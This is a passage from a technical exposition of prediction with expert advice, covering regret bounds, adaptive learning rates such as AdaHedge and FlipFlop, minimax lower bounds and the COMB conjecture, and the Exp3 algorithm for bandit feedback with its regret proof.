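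Regret can also be bounded when the experts form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) bounds the learner's regret against any probability distribution over such experts by $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from the starting weights.

For the square loss $(p-y)^2$ with $p$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, differentiating $e^{-\eta(p-y)^2}$ twice with respect to $p$ shows that it is concave where $(p-y)^2\le1/(2\eta)$. The largest learning rate that keeps it concave over the whole range is therefore $\eta=1/2$, and the regret is then at most $2\ln N$, about 13.8 for a thousand experts.

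Liu and Ding (2026), in *Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries*, apply this bound to software that searches a document for the evidence that answers a question. Before checking each passage, the software predicts whether the passage contains the evidence. If the evidence is one fixed stretch of text and the passages have $a$ distinct starting points and $b$ distinct end points, there are at most $ab+1$ possible patterns of correct labels, and each pattern serves as an expert. In the median document of one public data set, the larger of $a$ and $b$ is about 90, so the regret is at most about 18. They also prove that in the worst case the regret must grow with the logarithm of the larger of $a$ and $b$.

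The learner can do better still by predicting something other than the average. A loss is mixable at rate η if, for any shares, some prediction has a loss of at most $m_t$ whatever the outcome. When outcomes are 0 or 1, *Online Aggregation of Probability Forecasts with Confidence* (2021) gives such a prediction for the square loss at every rate up to η = 2:

$$p=\frac12-\frac1{2\eta}\ln\frac{\sum_n q(n)\,e^{-\eta f(n)^2}}{\sum_n q(n)\,e^{-\eta(1-f(n))^2}},$$

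where $f(n)$ is expert $n$'s forecast. This cuts the regret bound from $2\ln N$ to $\frac12\ln N$, or about 3.5 for a thousand experts.

Curvature of the loss even helps follow-the-leader. Suppose the loss is the squared distance, the outcomes lie within distance 1 of the origin, and there is one expert for every constant prediction in that region. The leader is then the mean of the past outcomes, which moves by at most $2/t$ in round $t$, and Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the regret is at most $8(1+\ln T)$.

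None of this applies to the absolute loss $|p-y|$, which is not exp-concave for any learning rate. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) makes the same distinction between the log loss and the pinball loss, a piecewise linear loss for quantile forecasts. Its regret bound for the pinball loss is again of order $\sqrt T$. A learner that must draw an action at random cannot benefit from curvature either, because its expected loss is linear in its probabilities.

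### A field test on electricity demand

Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, combined expert forecasts to predict national electricity demand one day ahead, for every hour in Slovakia and every half-hour in France. Their experts are specialised, meaning that each one forecasts only in some rounds, as a model of winter demand might. The learner averages the forecasts of the active experts and can assign each inactive expert the learner's own loss. Those rounds then add nothing to the regret against the inactive expert, so the basic proof still works and counts only the rounds in which that expert was active.

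Devaine and colleagues give particular attention to tuning the learning rate η, and a calculation with the square loss shows why it matters. If demand and forecasts stay within a band of width B, the safe rate is $1/(2B^2)$ and the regret bound is $2B^2\ln N$. With a band of 50,000 megawatts, 20 experts and a year of half-hourly forecasts, the bound guarantees the learner a root-mean-square error of at most about 1,360 megawatts if the best expert's is 1,000. The safe rate is small because it allows for errors of 50,000 megawatts, which competent experts never make. A learner that tunes η on past data can move towards the good experts much faster.

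### When the best expert loses little, or the experts agree

Even without curvature, a bound can use the losses that occur instead of the worst possible ones. Hoeffding's lemma charges η/8 for a round in which nobody loses anything. For $x$ between 0 and 1, however, $e^{-\eta x}\le1-(1-e^{-\eta})x$, so $\ln(W_{t+1}/W_t)\le-(1-e^{-\eta})\hat\ell_t$, and the right-hand side is zero in such a round. Combining this with the lower half of the basic proof gives

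$$\hat L_T\ \le\ \frac{\eta L^*+\ln N}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that tuning η to $L^*$ keeps regret to at most $\sqrt{2L^*\ln N}+\ln N$. If the best of ten experts loses 100 in total, the bound is about 24, however many rounds there are. It improves on the basic bound when the best expert's average loss is less than roughly a quarter per round. A learner that doesn't know $L^*$ can set η = 1, which keeps its total loss below $1.58(L^*+\ln N)$, or lower η as the best expert's loss so far grows, which doubles the main term of the regret bound.

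This bound misses another easy case. If all experts lose 0.9 in every round, $L^*$ is large, yet the learner cannot do worse than the best expert. What matters there is how much the losses differ within a round, as measured by their variance under the learner's shares,

$$v_t=\sum_n q_t(n)\big(\ell_t(n)-\hat\ell_t\big)^2.$$

Regret bounds in terms of the total $V_T=\sum_t v_t$ are called second-order bounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2007), in *Improved second-order bounds for prediction with expert advice*, derived one for exponential weights. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, states it as $4\sqrt{V_T\ln N}+2\ln N+\frac12$, for a learner that lowers η as the variance accumulates. The variance in a round is small when the experts agree or when one expert holds nearly all the weight. It never exceeds 1/4, so in the worst case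 the bound is still of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

### AdaHedge and FlipFlop

Under full information the learner can compute the mixability gap after every round, so it can tune η to the gap itself instead of to an upper bound on it. Van Erven, Koolen and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Hedge*, introduced AdaHedge on this principle. Their version restarts with a smaller η whenever the accumulated gap exceeds a budget of about $\ln N/\eta$. De Rooij and colleagues removed the restarts by setting

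$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln N}{\Delta_{t-1}}.$$

The learner starts with an infinite rate, so it follows the leader and splits its weight equally among tied experts. It lowers the rate only as the gap grows. The telescoping argument for decreasing rates gives $M_T-L^*\le\ln N/\eta_T\le\Delta_T$, so the regret is at most $2\Delta_T$.

To bound $\Delta_T$, consider its square. Round $t$ adds $2\delta_t\Delta_{t-1}+\delta_t^2$ to it, and $\Delta_{t-1}$ is $\ln N/\eta_t$. De Rooij and colleagues prove that $\delta_t/\eta_t\le\frac12v_t+\frac13\delta_t$ at any rate. Since $\delta_t\le1$, summing gives $\Delta_T^2\le V_T\ln N+(1+\frac23\ln N)\Delta_T$, and solving for $\Delta_T$ yields a regret of at most

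$$2\sqrt{V_T\ln N}+\tfrac43\ln N+2.$$

A companion bound replaces $V_T$ with $L^*(T-L^*)/T$ and $\frac43$ with $\frac{16}3$, so the regret is small when the best expert's total loss $L^*$ is near 0 or near $T$. AdaHedge does not need the range of the losses as an input, because multiplying all the losses by a positive constant leaves its weights unchanged.

AdaHedge can still be too cautious. De Rooij and colleagues test it on two sequences of 1,000 rounds with two experts. One is the alternating sequence from earlier, on which follow-the-leader does badly because the lead changes every round. In the other, expert 1 loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, then the experts take turns losing 1, and expert 2 keeps the lead to the end. The regret for three fixed rates is as follows.

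| | Follow the leader (η infinite) | η = 1 | η = 0.074 (tuned for 1,000 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead changes every round | 500 | 123 | 9.5 |
| Lead never changes | 0.5 | 75 | 10.2 |

On the sequence with a steady leader, AdaHedge's regret comes close to its worst-case bound. Early losses create a mixability gap, which lowers η. The lower η spreads the weights more evenly, and this adds to the gap in the following rounds.

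De Rooij and colleagues' remedy, FlipFlop, alternates between following the leader and using AdaHedge's rate. It keeps a separate total of the gap for each mode and switches when the current mode's total exceeds a fixed multiple of the other's. Its regret is at most 4.64 plus 5.64 times the regret of follow-the-leader, and also at most $5.64\sqrt{L^*(T-L^*)\ln N/T}$ plus terms of order $\ln N$. Running Hedge over the two strategies would not achieve this, since it can add regret of order $\sqrt T$ even when both strategies have almost none. But the constants are large. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and a best expert that loses half the time, FlipFlop's bound is about 529 and AdaHedge's is 166.

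### Random losses and the decreasing rate

Suppose the loss vectors are independent draws from one distribution and the best expert's mean loss is lower than every other expert's by a gap of at least $g$. Then a learner can keep the regret from growing without adaptive tuning. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the decreasing rate $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ keeps the pseudo-regret below $(4\ln N+25)/g$ for every $T$. After roughly $\ln N/g^2$ rounds, the best expert very probably has a clear lead, and the other experts' combined share drops below one half at about the same time. Their shares then shrink like $e^{-cg\sqrt t}$ for some constant $c$, which is fast enough for the total regret to converge. No learner can improve on the order $\ln N/g$. Because the constants are large, the bound is useful only over many rounds. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, it is 342, which is below $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ only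 after about 51,000 rounds. In their simulation of that case, the decreasing rate does about as well as AdaHedge and follow-the-leader.

The fixed rate tuned for a known horizon lacks this property. Suppose one expert always loses 0 and another always loses 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the fixed rate of 0.024 gives a regret of about 30, because the learner takes dozens of rounds to move its weight away from the expert that always loses 1. The decreasing rate starts high and gives a regret of about 1.1. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the doubling trick has the same defect as the fixed rate, and conclude that the decreasing rate is preferable even when the learner knows T.

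The decreasing rate does poorly when another expert is only slightly worse than the best one and the difference between them has little noise. If one expert loses 0 and another 0.01 in every round, follow-the-leader has a regret of 0.005 and AdaHedge's stays below 0.01, but the decreasing rate's climbs towards 59. The rate is low enough to guard against noise of size 1, but these losses have no noise. Mourtada and Gaïffas generalise the example through the Bernstein condition, which limits the mean squared difference between an expert's loss and the best expert's in terms of the mean difference. Algorithms with suitable second-order bounds can use this condition to reach a regret of order $\ln N$ on losses where the decreasing rate has one of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

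An intermediate case between random and adversarial losses has random losses that an adversary may alter by a total of at most $C$. Ito shows that the decreasing rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ then gives regret of order $\ln N/g+\sqrt{C\ln N/g}$, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. Some bandit algorithms also do well on both random and adversarial losses.

### Losses without an upper limit

Without an upper limit on the losses, a regret guarantee needs some other restriction. Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume that, given the past, the expectation of $|\ell_t(n)|^{1+\epsilon}$ is at most θ, for some ε between 0 (excluded) and 1. Huge losses can then occur, but only rarely. They prove that the minimax pseudo-regret is of order

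$$(\theta T)^{\frac1{1+\epsilon}}(\ln N)^{\frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}}.$$

At ε = 1 this is $\sqrt{\theta T\ln N}$. At ε = 1/2 it grows like $T^{2/3}$.

The lower bound comes from rare, large losses. One expert never loses, but the learner doesn't know which one it is. In each round, each of the other experts loses $B=(\theta/g)^{1/\epsilon}$ with probability $g/B$, so its mean loss is $g$. For θ = 1, ε = 1/2 and $g$ = 0.1, that is a loss of 100 about once in a thousand rounds. Each of these experts looks exactly like the best one until its first loss, which rules it out, and ruling out nine of them takes over 2,000 rounds on average.

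Earlier algorithms for the case ε = 1 incur an extra factor in their regret that grows as a power of N when ε is smaller. They leave spikes out of the weight update but still add their squares to the quantity that sets the learning rate, so one spike makes all later updates too small. Shibukawa and Ito replace the square $x^2$ of an instantaneous regret with $\min(x^2/s,|x|)$, where $s$ is the scale so far. This is at most $s^{-\epsilon}|x|^{1+\epsilon}$ for every ε, so their learner attains the minimax rate without knowing ε or θ. Under bandit feedback, no algorithm can do so without further assumptions.

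If the learner knows ε and θ, exponential weights on truncated regrets are optimal on both adversarial losses and random losses with a gap. The version that exploits a gap without knowing ε and θ has an extra factor involving $\ln T$ in its regret bound. Whether any algorithm can avoid this factor is an open problem.

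## How close exponential weighting comes to the best possible regret

No proof can lower the tuned forecaster's regret bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, because some loss sequences make the forecaster's regret reach that bound. A different learner can guarantee lower regret, by about a third with two experts, but the possible improvement shrinks to zero as the number of experts grows.

### What fair coins force on every learner

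Suppose again that a separate fair coin decides whether each expert loses 1 or 0 in each round. Every learner then loses T/2 on average, and the best expert does better by luck. Each expert's total loss has mean T/2 and standard deviation $\sqrt T/2$, and for large T it is nearly Gaussian. The expected regret is therefore about

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{2}\ \mathbb{E}\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_N),$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables.

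The chance that one such variable exceeds $x$ is roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, so about $Ne^{-x^2/2}$ of the $N$ variables do. This number falls to one at $x=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is about where the largest variable lies. Putting this value into the formula gives a regret of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$, the same as the forecaster's upper bound. At least one loss table must give the learner a regret no smaller than the average over tables, and Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues used this to prove that the constant in the bound is optimal for large $N$ and $T$.

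The lower and upper bounds on regret approach each other slowly as the number of experts grows. With ten experts, coin-flip losses force a regret of $0.77\sqrt T$, which is 72% of the forecaster's upper bound. The ratio rises to 87% for a thousand experts and 93% for a million.

If N is even, the adversary can do better by picking half of the experts at random in each round and making only those lose. Each expert still loses with probability 1/2, so the learner still loses T/2. But one expert's loss now makes another's less likely, which spreads the totals further apart and multiplies the regret by $\sqrt{N/(N-1)}$. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, no learner can guarantee a regret much below 81, while the forecaster guarantees at most 107.

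### The forecaster's own worst case

With a fixed learning rate η, the forecaster's regret is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) gives a loss table for even N on which both terms are exact to leading order.

The adversary divides the experts into two equal groups and alternates which group loses 1. At the start of each pair of rounds all experts have equal weight, so the learner loses 1/2. The group that lost nothing then has slightly more than half of the weight. That group loses 1 in the second round, so the learner loses $e^\eta/(1+e^\eta)$, or about $1/2+\eta/4$. Over the two rounds every expert loses exactly 1 and the learner loses about η/4 more. This is about η/8 per round, which matches the upper bound from Hoeffding's lemma.

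For the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds, the adversary gives one expert a loss of 0 and all the others a loss of 1. After $s$ of these rounds, the learner's loss in the next round is its remaining weight on the others, $(N-1)/(N-1+e^{\eta s})$. These losses sum to about $\ln N/\eta$, because the run is much longer than $1/\eta$, which is of order $\sqrt T$. The run still takes up a vanishing fraction of the game as $T$ grows. With two experts, 10,000 rounds and the tuned rate of 0.0235, the 9,000 alternating rounds add about 26 to the learner's regret and the run of 1,000 rounds adds about 30, for a total close to the bound of 59. The same table of losses produces both contributions for every fixed rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, so tuning cannot bring the worst-case regret below $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

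When N is odd, the experts cannot be split into two equal teams, and the lower bound that Gravin and colleagues prove has an extra factor of $\sqrt{1-1/N^2}$, which is 0.943 for three experts and 0.980 for five. Against a fixed learning rate, the adversary can remove this factor. It favours one expert until that expert holds half of the weight, then alternates between favouring that expert and favouring all the others, and finally favours the same expert for a run of rounds. The alternation again adds η/8 to the regret per round, and the opening and closing runs together add $\ln N/\eta$. The forecaster's bound is therefore exact to leading order for odd N too.

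Changing the learning rate η during the game has limited benefit. For even N, Gravin and colleagues show that the best decreasing schedule has the same worst-case regret as the best fixed rate. They also prove a lower bound of two thirds of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ for learners that vary η in any way, including drawing it at random in each round, again with the extra factor when N is odd. A learner that knew when the final run would start could raise η at that moment and avoid most of the regret from the run. The adversary prevents this by drawing the length of the run at random between 0 and $T^{3/4}$. Mixing in some games that consist only of alternation raises the constant from two thirds to 0.68.

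### Two experts and a random walk

For two experts, the minimax regret has an exact solution. As in the earlier two-action example, suppose the adversary tosses a fair coin each round to decide which expert loses 1. Let $d$ be expert 1's lead after $T$ rounds. The learner loses $T/2$ on average. The two experts lose $T$ between them, so the better one loses $(T-|d|)/2$, and the expected regret is half the mean of $|d|$. The lead is a random walk with steps of ±1, so $d$ is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\sqrt T$ and mean absolute value $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$. The expected regret is therefore about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or $0.399\sqrt T$, which is Cover's value.

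There is also a learner that never does worse. With $m$ rounds left, including the current one, let $h(d,m)$ be half the expected distance from zero of a random walk that starts at $d$ and takes $m$ steps. The learner follows expert 1 with probability

$$q=\frac12+\frac{h(d+1,m-1)-h(d-1,m-1)}{2}.$$

Let $A$ be the learner's total loss minus the average of the two experts' total losses. The final regret is then $A+|d|/2$. We track $A+h(d,m)$.

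If expert 2 loses the round, $d$ rises by 1 and $A$ changes by $1/2-q$. If expert 1 loses, $d$ falls by 1 and $A$ changes by $q-1/2$. The choice of $q$ makes the new value of $A+h$ the same in both cases, namely the old $A$ plus the average of $h(d+1,m-1)$ and $h(d-1,m-1)$. By the definition of the walk this average is $h(d,m)$, so $A+h$ has not changed. If both experts lose 1 or neither does, $A$ and $d$ stay as they are while $h$ can only fall, because the walk is one step shorter. The learner's regret is therefore at most $h(0,T)$, which is also what the coin-tossing adversary forces. It is 3.98 for 100 rounds. (Losses strictly between 0 and 1 give the adversary no extra power.)

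Under the formula for $q$, the learner follows expert 1 with the probability that this expert would finish ahead if fair coins decided all the later rounds, counting a tie as one half.

The rule also shows where the forecaster does worse than the optimal learner. Suppose T is 10,000 and expert 1 leads by 50. With 5,000 rounds to go, the optimal learner and the tuned forecaster both follow expert 1 with probability 0.76. With 100 rounds to go, expert 2 would have to win 75 of them to tie, so the optimal learner almost never follows it. The forecaster still follows expert 2 with probability 0.24, because its weights depend on the lead and not on the time remaining.

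### The game as a differential equation

With more experts, the state of the game is the list $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ of the learner's regrets so far against each of them. Let $V_m(x)$ be the expected final regret if both sides play as well as possible for $m$ more rounds, so that $V_0(x)$ is the largest $x_i$. In each round the adversary chooses which experts escape a loss. Write $v_i=1$ for those that escape and $v_i=0$ for those that lose 1. A learner who follows expert $i$ with probability $q_i$ escapes with probability $\sum_iq_iv_i$, so its regret against expert $i$ changes by $v_i-\sum_jq_jv_j$ on average. Adding the same amount to every regret adds that amount to the final regret, which gives the recursion

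$$V_m(x)=\min_q\max_v\Big[V_{m-1}(x+v)-\sum_iq_iv_i\Big].$$

When many rounds remain, one round changes $x$ very little compared with the scale on which $V$ bends, and a Taylor expansion is accurate:

$$V(x+v)-V(x)\approx\sum_iv_i\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}+\frac12\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j\frac{\partial^2V}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

The first sum is of order 1 and the second is of order $1/\sqrt m$. Unless the learner cancels the first sum, the adversary can gain a constant amount in each round. The learner cancels it by setting $q_i=\partial V/\partial x_i$. These derivatives form a probability distribution because they are nonnegative, since a larger regret never helps the learner, and sum to 1, since raising all the regrets by $c$ raises $V$ by $c$. An expert's probability is the rate at which the final regret would grow with the current regret against that expert.

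Only the second sum is left, and the adversary chooses $v$ to make it as large as possible. After dividing regrets by $\sqrt T$ and time by T, the limit $U(\tau,x)$, with τ the time remaining, satisfies

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial\tau}=\frac12\max_v\sum_{i,j}v_iv_j\frac{\partial^2U}{\partial x_i\partial x_j},\qquad U(0,x)=\max_ix_i.$$

This is a heat equation in which the adversary picks the direction of the diffusion. Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn proved that if all experts start level, the minimax regret of the T-round game divided by $\sqrt T$ converges to $U(1,0)$ as T grows. With two experts, the only useful direction is $v=(1,0)$, and the gradient of the solution is the large-T form of the random-walk rule.

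To hide its choice, the adversary tosses a fair coin each round. On heads, the experts marked 1 in $v$ incur no loss and the others lose 1, and on tails the losses are reversed. Each expert therefore loses with probability 1/2, and every learner loses $T/2$ on average. The adversary only decides how to split the experts into the two groups.

Mathematicians have solved the equation for up to five experts. The five-expert constant comes from *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026).

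| Experts | Minimax regret divided by $\sqrt T$ | Forecaster's bound divided by $\sqrt T$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ | 0.589 | 1.48 |
| 3 | $2\sqrt2/(3\sqrt\pi)\approx0.532$ | 0.741 | 1.39 |
| 4 | $\sqrt{\pi/8}\approx0.627$ | 0.833 | 1.33 |
| 5 | $45\pi^{3/2}/(256\sqrt2)\approx0.692$ | 0.897 | 1.30 |

The two-thirds lower bound for varying rates is weaker than the lower bound that every learner faces. Two thirds of the forecaster's bound is below the minimax regret in every row, and with six or more experts it is also below the regret that the random halves force.

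Much of the work behind the table concerns a game of random length, which ends after each round with a small probability δ. Its minimax regret, when all experts start level, is a constant divided by $\sqrt\delta$. For up to five experts, the fixed-length constant is $2/\sqrt\pi\approx1.128$ times the random-length one. This is because a single strategy is optimal at every horizon, so the random-length regret is the fixed-length regret averaged over an exponentially distributed length τ, and the mean of $\sqrt\tau$ is $\sqrt\pi/2$ when τ is scaled to mean 1. Calder and Drenska (2026) prove in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* that the ratio tends to $2/\sqrt\pi$ as the number of experts N grows, but they say it is open whether the ratio equals $2/\sqrt\pi$ for any N above five.

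The optimal learner for a game of random length resembles the forecaster more closely. With two experts, it follows the trailing one with probability $\frac12e^{-\sqrt{2\delta}\,d}$, which decays exponentially with the lead $d$ and does not depend on the current round. For large N, not knowing the horizon adds almost nothing to the regret. Calder and Drenska cite a recent algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret after $t$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{t\ln N/2}$ times a factor that tends to 1 as N grows, for every $t$ at once. The bound for the decreasing learning rate is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

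### COMB and the strategies that beat it

Gravin, Peres and Sivan proposed a simple candidate for the optimal adversary in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014). In each round, the adversary ranks the experts from best to worst and tosses a coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked experts avoid a loss. They named this strategy COMB after the alternating pattern 10101…, in which 1 marks the experts in one of the two groups. They proved it optimal for three experts in the random-length game and conjectured that, when all experts start level, it is optimal to leading order for any number of experts.

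Several results supported the conjecture that COMB is asymptotically optimal. Abbasi Yadkori, Bartlett and Gabillon (2017) showed that COMB is optimal for three experts in the fixed-length game, up to a small additive term. Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2020), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*, proved the conjecture for four experts in the random-length game, and a companion paper treated the fixed-length game. Kobzar, Kohn and Wang showed that in the fixed-length game COMB does at least as well, to leading order, as picking a random half of the experts in each round. Picking random halves already forces regret of $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ when N is large, so any shortfall of COMB from the optimum is a vanishing share of the regret as N grows.

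COMB is meant to split the experts into two sides that are as evenly matched as possible. But Calder, Drenska and Mosaphir (2025) point out in *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* that the sides are not quite even, since each odd-ranked expert is at least as good as the even-ranked one below it. With five experts, the odd side also has one more member.

Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*, found by computer that a different split does better than the comb for five experts. This split, written 10100, puts the best and third-best experts on one side and the other three on the other. Any adversary that lets each expert escape with probability 1/2 makes the learner's choices irrelevant, so comparing two such adversaries only requires computing how far ahead the leading expert gets. Calder and colleagues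 then solved the differential equation numerically for up to ten experts. They conjectured that 10100 is the only fixed pattern that is optimal in every state with five experts, and that no fixed pattern is optimal in every state with six or more.

Both conjectures were proved in 2026. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE*, found a formula for the five-expert solution and proved that 10100 attains the maximum in the equation at every state. Their proof reduces to 21 inequalities in one variable, which a computer checked in exact arithmetic. Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos (2026), in *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping*, independently found the same solution by studying a random process, and their proof needs no computer certificates. Both papers treat the random-length game, and Calder and Drenska also extended the result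 to the fixed-length game.

For six or more experts, Calder and Drenska's argument eliminates the patterns in stages.

1. If all but the top five experts are hopelessly far behind, the game is nearly a five-expert game. A pattern that is optimal everywhere must therefore begin with 10100, which already rules out COMB.
2. If one expert is far ahead of all the others, an optimal pattern can put at most one other expert on the leader's side. The only pattern left is 10100…0.
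3. If three experts are level and far ahead of the rest, who are also level with one another, this last pattern would make the solution curve more than the equation allows.

An optimal adversary for six or more experts must therefore regroup them as the gaps between them change. Choosing at random among fixed patterns does not help, and neither does letting the pattern depend on the time remaining. Nobody has yet identified the optimal strategy.

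The original conjecture is narrower than these theorems because it concerns only games that start with all experts tied. For five experts, Calder and Drenska prove that COMB attains the maximum if and only if the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are tied. A complete tie meets this condition, so COMB's failure in other states does not by itself refute the conjecture. A refutation must also show that a game played with COMB from a complete tie spends enough time in states where COMB is inferior.

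There is good reason to expect that it does. Suppose that the top two experts are level and well clear of the third and fourth, who are level with each other. COMB puts the members of each pair on opposite sides of the coin, so every toss favours one over the other, and the gap within each pair behaves like the distance of a random walk from zero. This argument is heuristic, and the discrete game needs a careful proof. Calder and Drenska have announced a proof for five or more experts in a companion paper, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The conjecture is proved for up to four experts. For five or more, the published evidence against it when all experts start level is still numerical.

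## Exp3: exponential weights when only the chosen action's loss is seen

Under bandit feedback, the learner cannot run the exponentially weighted forecaster on its actions, because the weight update needs all K losses and the learner sees only one.

If the learner records the observed loss for the drawn action and zero for the others, good actions look bad because they are drawn often, and regret can grow linearly in $T$. Suppose action 1 always loses 0.4 and action 2 always loses 0.6. If the learner draws action 1 with probability $p$, the recorded total of action 1 grows by $0.4p$ per round on average, and that of action 2 by $0.6(1-p)$. The two rates are equal at $p=0.6$. When $p$ is higher, action 1's total grows faster and the learner moves towards action 2, and when $p$ is lower the reverse happens. The learner therefore stays near $p=0.6$ and loses about 0.48 per round, compared with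 0.4 for always drawing action 1, so its regret is about $0.08T$.

### The importance-weighted estimate

The remedy is to divide the observed loss by the probability with which the learner drew the action:

$$\tilde\ell_t(i)=\begin{cases}\ell_t(i)/p_t(i) & \text{if } I_t=i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the learner draws from three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, gets the third and sees a loss of 0.5. The estimates are then 0, 0 and 5. The third estimate exceeds the maximum loss of 1, but the learner makes it only one time in ten, so its mean is $0.1\times5=0.5$, the true loss. In general, the estimate for action $i$ is $\ell_t(i)/p_t(i)$ with probability $p_t(i)$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $\ell_t(i)$ for every action, including those the learner did not draw.

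However, the estimates are noisy. The mean square of the third action's estimate is $0.1\times25=2.5$, ten times the square of the true loss. If the first action had the same loss, its estimate would have a mean square of only about 0.36. In general, the mean square of action $i$'s estimate is $\ell_t(i)^2/p_t(i)$, so the estimates are noisiest for the actions the learner seldom draws.

The estimate has the right mean only if the adversary fixes the losses without seeing the draw. For example, an adversary that saw the draw could give a loss of 1 to the drawn action and 0 to the rest. The estimate for action $i$ would then average 1, while the action's actual loss would average $p_t(i)$.

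### The algorithm

Exp3 is the exponentially weighted forecaster run on these estimates. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". The learner must try actions to find out about them (exploration) while mostly using the ones that look good (exploitation). In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version for losses, the learner chooses a learning rate η and starts with an estimated total loss $\tilde L(i)=0$ for every action. In each round $t$ it does the following.

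1. Compute $p_t(i)=e^{-\eta\tilde L(i)}\big/\sum_j e^{-\eta\tilde L(j)}$ for every action $i$.
2. Draw an action $I_t$ with these probabilities.
3. Suffer and observe the loss $\ell_t(I_t)$.
4. Add $\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$ to $\tilde L(I_t)$ and leave the other totals unchanged.

Here is one possible run on the losses from the earlier five-round example, with A, B and C now as actions and η = 0.5 again.

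| Round | Losses of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Action drawn and loss seen | Estimated totals after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | B, 1 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.450, 0.100, 0.450 | A, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.450, 0.100, 0.450 | A, 1 | 2.22, 3, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.144, 0.644 | C, 0 | 2.22, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.212, 0.144, 0.644 | C, 1 | 2.22, 3, 1.55 |

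The true totals are 1, 3 and 3, so A is the best action, but the learner ends up favouring C. It drew A in the only round where A had a nonzero loss, and it did not see two of C's three losses. Rounds 2 and 4 changed nothing, because a loss of 0 gives an estimate of 0.

### The proof of the regret bound

The proof follows the total weight $W_t$ as in full information, with estimated losses in place of true ones. For every action $k$, with estimated total $\tilde L_T(k)$ after the last round, the lower half becomes

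$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1}\ \ge\ -\eta\tilde L_T(k)-\ln K.$$

For the other half of the proof, the change in one round is

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}=\sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\tilde\ell_t(i)}.$$

Hoeffding's lemma is no longer useful here, because its bound depends on how large an estimate can be but not on how little weight $p_t$ gives to a large one. The lemma's error term is $\eta^2/8$ times the squared range of the quantities in the exponent. That range was at most 1 for true losses, but for the estimates it is $\ell_t(I_t)/p_t(I_t)$. If every loss is 1, the squared range averages $\sum_i 1/p_t(i)$ over the draw of $I_t$. This is about 16.4 for the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it has no upper limit, because Exp3 can give an action an arbitrarily small probability.

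The replacement is the inequality

$$e^{-x}\le1-x+\frac{x^2}{2}\qquad\text{for } x\ge0.$$

The two sides are equal at 0, and the right side minus the left has slope $x-1+e^{-x}$, which is never negative. Applying it with $x=\eta\tilde\ell_t(i)$, and then using $\ln(1+u)\le u$, gives

$$\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\ \le\ -\eta\sum_i p_t(i)\tilde\ell_t(i)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_t(i)\tilde\ell_t(i)^2.$$

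Only the drawn action contributes to either sum. In the first, its probability cancels and leaves $\ell_t(I_t)$, the learner's actual loss. In the second, one factor of the probability survives and leaves $\ell_t(I_t)^2/p_t(I_t)$. This can be huge, but the learner draws action $i$ only with probability $p_t(i)$, so the average over the draw is

$$\sum_i p_t(i)\,\frac{\ell_t(i)^2}{p_t(i)}=\sum_i\ell_t(i)^2\ \le\ K.$$

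An action with probability 1/1000 and loss 1 adds 1,000 to the second sum when the learner draws it, which happens on average once in a thousand draws.

Adding up the rounds, the intermediate $W_t$ cancel as before. Combining the two halves and dividing by η gives, in every run and for every action $k$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t(I_t)-\tilde L_T(k)\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\ell_t(I_t)^2}{p_t(I_t)}.$$

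Now take expectations. Each estimate has the right mean given the past, so the expectation of $\tilde L_T(k)$ is the expected true total of action $k$. The last sum is at most $TK$ on average. The pseudo-regret therefore satisfies

$$\overline R_T\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta TK}{2},$$

and $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$ makes the right-hand side

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$
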